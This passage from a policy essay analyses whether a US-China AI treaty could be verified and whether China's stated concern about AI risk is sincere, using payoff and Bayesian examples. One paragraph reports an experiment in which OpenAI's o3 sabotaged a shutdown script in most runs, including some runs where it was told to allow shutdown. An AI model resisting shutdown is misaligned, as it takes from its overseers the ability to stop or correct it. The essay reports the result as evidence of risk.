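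Eight months would be four times as long as the quick response takes, and most of the time the slow one takes. The US advantage in chips may matter more. If the AI Futures Project is right that a developer with a tenth of the computing power needs six times as long to complete an intelligence explosion, China would gain little by leaving the agreement, provided the United States restarted development promptly.

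This insurance can run out during an agreement. If China doubled its computing power every year while America's stood still, China would catch up in a little over three years. If America's grew by 50 per cent a year, catching up would take eight years. A treaty that limited only how countries use their chips would allow this, so the treaty would also need to limit how many chips they build. Those limits would have to apply to American construction too, because new American power stations and data centres would look to China just like preparations to withdraw.

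The country in the lead may also see no reason to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty gives up the American lead. Wildeford and Delaney note that a settlement would lock in the present balance of power, and that the United States may not want to forgo a bid for dominance. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that also published Koch and colleagues' study, argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up.

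A made-up example shows how a lead affects a country's decision to sign. Suppose each side values winning the race at 1, losing it at 0, a catastrophe at −5 and an agreement at 0.3. If racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a country with an even chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided values the race at −0.05 and prefers to sign. A country whose chance is 95 per cent values it at about 0.36 and prefers to compete. That country would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent, because the race would then be worth only about 0.06.

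## How each camp's reading of Chinese concern shapes its verdict

Chinese leaders would put their own estimate of the risk into that calculation. Some Americans think Beijing is seriously worried about losing control of AI, while others think it only says so. Americans also disagree about whether inspectors could catch a cheating government in time. Xi's private fears don't affect how well inspection tools such as power meters work, so in principle a person could hold any of the four combinations of views.

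Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, answer no to both questions. The treaty supporter in Scott Alexander's March 2026 dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, gives a cautious yes to both. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but that trusting it is unrealistic. Thorbecke also reports Anthropic's view that a pause would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce. Dong also treats Chinese concern as real, and calls verifiable AI safety an early-stage field.

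| | Verification could work | Verification is still weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese concern is real | The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* | Thorbecke; Dong |
| Chinese concern is not real | None found | Dodge and Hochberg |

Someone in the empty cell would believe that Chinese leaders do not fear AI and that inspections could make them comply anyway. This is the purest form of the claim that verification makes sincerity irrelevant. Plan A comes close because it proposes a deal meant to be worth having even if China cheats as much as it can, but it does not assume that Chinese concern is fake. Ronald Reagan held a similar combination of views about the Soviet Union. He called it an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a missile treaty with on-site inspections in 1987.

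The cell may be empty because distrust raises the standard that verification has to meet. An American who thinks China has a lot to gain by cheating needs a better chance of detection than one who thinks it has little to gain. The two could agree that inspectors would catch 80 per cent of violations and still disagree about whether verification was strong. People who are sure China would cheat also have little reason to study inspection methods closely.

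### Dodge and Hochberg's case against any agreement

Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They think China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. In their view, Chinese leaders know that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War. They also think China wants arms control because it is behind, especially in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

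Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". The same model might help a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist in one day, and an inspector counting equipment would notice no change. Countries compete over chip-hours, models, engineers and electricity, none of which Dodge and Hochberg consider suitable for inspections or limits. They state in a footnote that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument and that they then edited it.

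The example of the versatile model is a good objection to rules about how people use AI, but a much weaker one to a cap on training, because inspectors at a declared data centre would count chip-hours. Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger case about undeclared chips. They cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services.

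Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and talent, and to develop AI as quickly as possible. They think the West could keep control of these inputs for up to ten years. They can consistently cite smuggling as proof that a treaty is unenforceable and still recommend stricter controls on the same chips, because leaky export controls slow China down without slowing America, whereas a leaky treaty could halt American companies while China advanced. However, anything that helped Washington trace chips to keep them from China would also help it verify a treaty.

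Weak verification alone would not justify rejecting every agreement. In the earlier example, where being deceived was five times as bad as a working agreement was good, the United States needed to be 83 per cent confident of Chinese compliance if it had no chance of detecting a violation. An American who was 90 per cent confident would therefore sign without any inspections. Dodge and Hochberg could drop their claim that China intends to cheat and still reject a halt, but only if they kept enough doubt about its intentions, for example by putting the chance of compliance at 50 per cent.

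Dodge and Hochberg would need to doubt China much more to reject a less demanding agreement. If Chinese cheating on a warning agreement would harm the United States only a fifth as much as Chinese compliance would benefit it, signing would make sense at any confidence in compliance above 17 per cent. "Arms control" includes both halts and hotlines, but Dodge and Hochberg's argument is much stronger against halts.

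The fact that China is behind does not show that it would cheat. Like the unworried government described earlier, it might keep an agreement that inspectors could enforce. But the United States would give up part of its lead even if China complied perfectly. That objection applies regardless of China's intentions or the quality of inspections. Only an American worried about where the race was heading would have a reason to accept the loss.

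Dodge and Hochberg seem worried about AI. They describe an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. They conclude that AI is starting to act to protect itself and that controlling its spread is "incredibly important". But they do not consider that the experiment might also have alarmed Chinese officials, who can read about it too.

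### Why Alexander's supporter mentions Xi

In Alexander's satirical dialogue, the supporter keeps proposing a pause that both countries would observe, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused alone. In case the opponent's real worry is that China would never agree, the supporter says that low-level talks with Chinese scientists have been fairly successful and that China has more reason to pause than America because it is losing the race. The supporter adds that Xi has expressed some concern about AI risk, "nothing super-strong, but more than our government has done".

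In case the opponent thinks China would sign and then cheat, the supporter proposes light-touch monitoring of data centres in both countries, which would be less intrusive than past nuclear inspections. The opponent ignores this proposal. Dodge and Hochberg are more serious opponents because they address a mutual agreement and explain why they think monitoring would fail.

Even if the monitoring would work, it cannot give a government a reason to sign a treaty or let the monitors in. The supporter therefore needs some other reason, such as Xi's concern, to think Beijing would want a pause.

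Being behind in AI would give China a reason to want a pause, and it is easier to establish that China is behind than what Xi privately believes. Dodge and Hochberg use the same fact to argue against a treaty. But China would lose this reason if it caught up, whereas a government that was afraid of AI would still have a reason to stay in the agreement. Xi's concern is therefore most useful to supporters of a treaty as grounds for thinking that a pause would last. But mentioning it also invites an argument about his sincerity that supporters cannot win and, on the question of cheating, do not need to have.

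The supporter is probably too confident about monitoring. The proposed pause would stop companies from training new models but let them continue to run existing ones, so inspectors would have to tell training from inference. Researchers have done that well on single chips. The supporter says that "the math mostly works out", but nobody has shown that the monitoring equipment works in a large data centre whose owner is trying to fool it.

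### Talks that need concern more than inspections

Chinese concern plays a different part in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The talks made no meaningful progress.

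By May 2026, Singer thought a better conversation was possible because China had begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Such testing is better evidence of concern than a speech because it takes money and skilled staff. But it is mainly evidence of the researchers' concern, and they do not decide whether China signs a treaty.

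Singer wants the two governments to compare ways of testing models, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. Each side would keep some methods secret, such as how it gets models to disclose sensitive data. Singer doesn't discuss verification, and the proposal needs very little of it. If China again sent diplomats who cared only about export controls, the Americans would waste time but not fall behind in a race. The talks would be more useful if China's concern were sincere, but they would be fairly safe even if it weren't.

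Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its export controls in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures. He thinks the United States should refuse such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024, and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Thorbecke also wants to keep chips and tariffs out of the safety talks. One good reason is that a government hoping for chips would have an incentive to sound worried, which would make its statements even harder to interpret.

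### Preparing without trust

IFP does not base its plan on a judgement of Chinese sincerity. It recommends steps that would have few drawbacks or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research proved harmless, and Washington could take most of them alone. American intelligence agencies would find out where foreign rivals keep large amounts of computing power and what the rivals use it for, much as the agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. IFP expects these agencies would have to do much of the checking if Washington and Beijing wanted a deal before better inspection technology was ready.

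IFP models the research on Project Vela, the Pentagon research agency's program for checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. In the dialogue with China, American officials would discuss which verification technologies the two countries might use, and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party. IFP thinks its proposals could also, in the best case, extend the American lead to more than two years.

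IFP does have a reason to expect China to become interested in an agreement later. It reports that training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year, so dangerous abilities will eventually spread, and Chinese companies may then face the same risks as American ones. This forecast about China's interests could be correct even if Xi is not worried today.

Some former American officials also see a benefit in talking to an insincere government. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports their view that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this argument too, which gives them a reason to be less frank in the talks.

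### The evidence about Chinese concern

People who think Beijing is worried can cite Xi's address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for better measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the China specialist Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Chinese researchers were also publishing about 60 per cent more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited by Thorbecke.

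Those who doubt China's sincerity can point out that its foreign ministry dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering" in September (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model to attack about 30 organisations in 2025, the same year China's premier presented a plan for global AI governance.

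In September 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes fake accounts and intermediaries that disguised where requests came from. The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, a weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development.

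Distillation is common elsewhere and not illegal, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. When American officials complained about it at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. China's commerce ministry countered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

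An AI treaty would require Beijing to police its own companies when doing so slowed China down, and it has not shown much willingness to do that on distillation. That record is more relevant to China's reliability than to whether its leaders fear catastrophe, since a government could be afraid of superintelligence and still let its companies copy a rival's chatbot.

Xi's speech is ambiguous as well. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, or a preference for domestic technology. She finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment, which is whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in the same forum that, as Chinese models catch up, Beijing has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. Suppose a worried government would give such a speech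 90 per cent of the time, and an unworried one seeking influence abroad would give it 70 per cent of the time. Someone who was 50 per cent sure that Beijing was worried before the speech should be only 56 per cent sure after it.

Chinese leaders may also worry about different risks than American researchers do. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor describes how officials reacted to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. They first suspected hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later they worried that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecoms networks and infrastructure remained exposed. That worry gives Beijing a reason to want rules on cyberattacks, but not necessarily a halt to training.

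The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI system by simply shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. A government that believes this would work has little reason to fear building such a system, so deterring that government would take better inspections.

Even the success of Chinese AI companies fits both readings. The online discussion *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* opened with the claim that China's powerful open models had disproved the idea that the Communist Party was scared of AI. A commenter replied that the party still valued stability and control, and that China was merely following close behind America, as everyone had expected.

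### One alarm, two conclusions

Inspections would produce better evidence than speeches do, but people would still interpret it in the light of what they already believed. Imagine a monitor that raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases when a government is cheating and in 5 per cent when it is not. If p is the probability that someone gave to cheating before the alarm, the probability afterwards should be

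0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05 × (1 − p)).

After an alarm, someone who thought cheating was 1 per cent likely should raise that estimate to about 14 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent should raise it to about 94 per cent. If 1 per cent of 10,000 governments cheat, the monitor correctly accuses 80 and wrongly accuses 495, so most alarms are false. If half of them cheat, it correctly accuses 4,000 and wrongly accuses 250.

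Both people have reasoned correctly from the same alarm, but one thinks it is probably a mistake, while the other thinks a violation is almost proven and may suspect the first of making excuses for Beijing.

| Probability of cheating, beforehand | After one alarm | After two alarms | After one check with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 17% |

More evidence would bring their estimates closer together. After two alarms, both would think cheating more likely than not. After three checks with no alarm, the person who began at 50 per cent would put the chance of cheating at about 1 per cent. These figures assume that the checks are independent. Real ones might not be, because a new cooling system that set off the first false alarm could easily set off the second.

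The two people must also agree about how good the monitor is. If the sceptic thinks a clever cheater would set it off only 20 per cent of the time, it would take 27 checks without an alarm, instead of three, to bring the sceptic's estimate down from 50 to 1 per cent. Doubts about verification and doubts about China reinforce each other in this way too. Someone with both will learn very little from a clean record, so China might comply for years and get almost no credit for it.

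Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand how to respond to each kind of alarm. A site visit would be sensible whether the chance of cheating was 14 or 94 per cent, so people who disagreed about China could still agree to send inspectors, though they would find it much harder to agree on sanctions.

### How Chinese writers read American concern

Chinese writers have similar doubts about the United States. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that warned of grave risks from AI and described its development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. China's foreign ministry rebuked him on 14 September. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards. A Chinese official reading Amodei's essay could reasonably conclude that some Americans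 see the danger of AI as a reason for America to win the race.

Dong argues that American talk of safety, through terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold", also serves industrial policy, but does not deny that the risks are real. Dong cites Mythos, which Anthropic at first released only to selected institutions for safety reasons, and writes that access corresponded more closely to geopolitical camps than to safety records.

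Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In his July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a remark Thorbecke connects to American blacklists and export controls.

These controls are about as ambiguous as Xi's speech. An American government that feared what China might do with advanced AI would restrict chip sales, and so would one that only wanted to stay ahead. IFP's plan has the same problem. IFP thinks its recommended tighter controls could raise America's advantage in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. To a Chinese planner, that would look much more like an attempt to win than preparation for a pause.

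Chinese officials could also dispute Dodge and Hochberg's claim that American law makes the United States a reliable partner. Courts can hold companies to a treaty while it is in force, but they might not stop a president from leaving it. Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

If China could verify American compliance well enough, it would not need to know why Americans talk about safety. Until then, it has at least as much reason to worry about sincerity as Washington does, because the United States is ahead and so has fewer selfish reasons to stop. China also has to decide which Americans to listen to. Many of the people who build American models have publicly asked for help preparing to slow down. But Lee reports that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would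 benefit only China, and said before meeting Xi in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In China, Xi warns about losing control of AI, while half of the leading developers publish no safety results.
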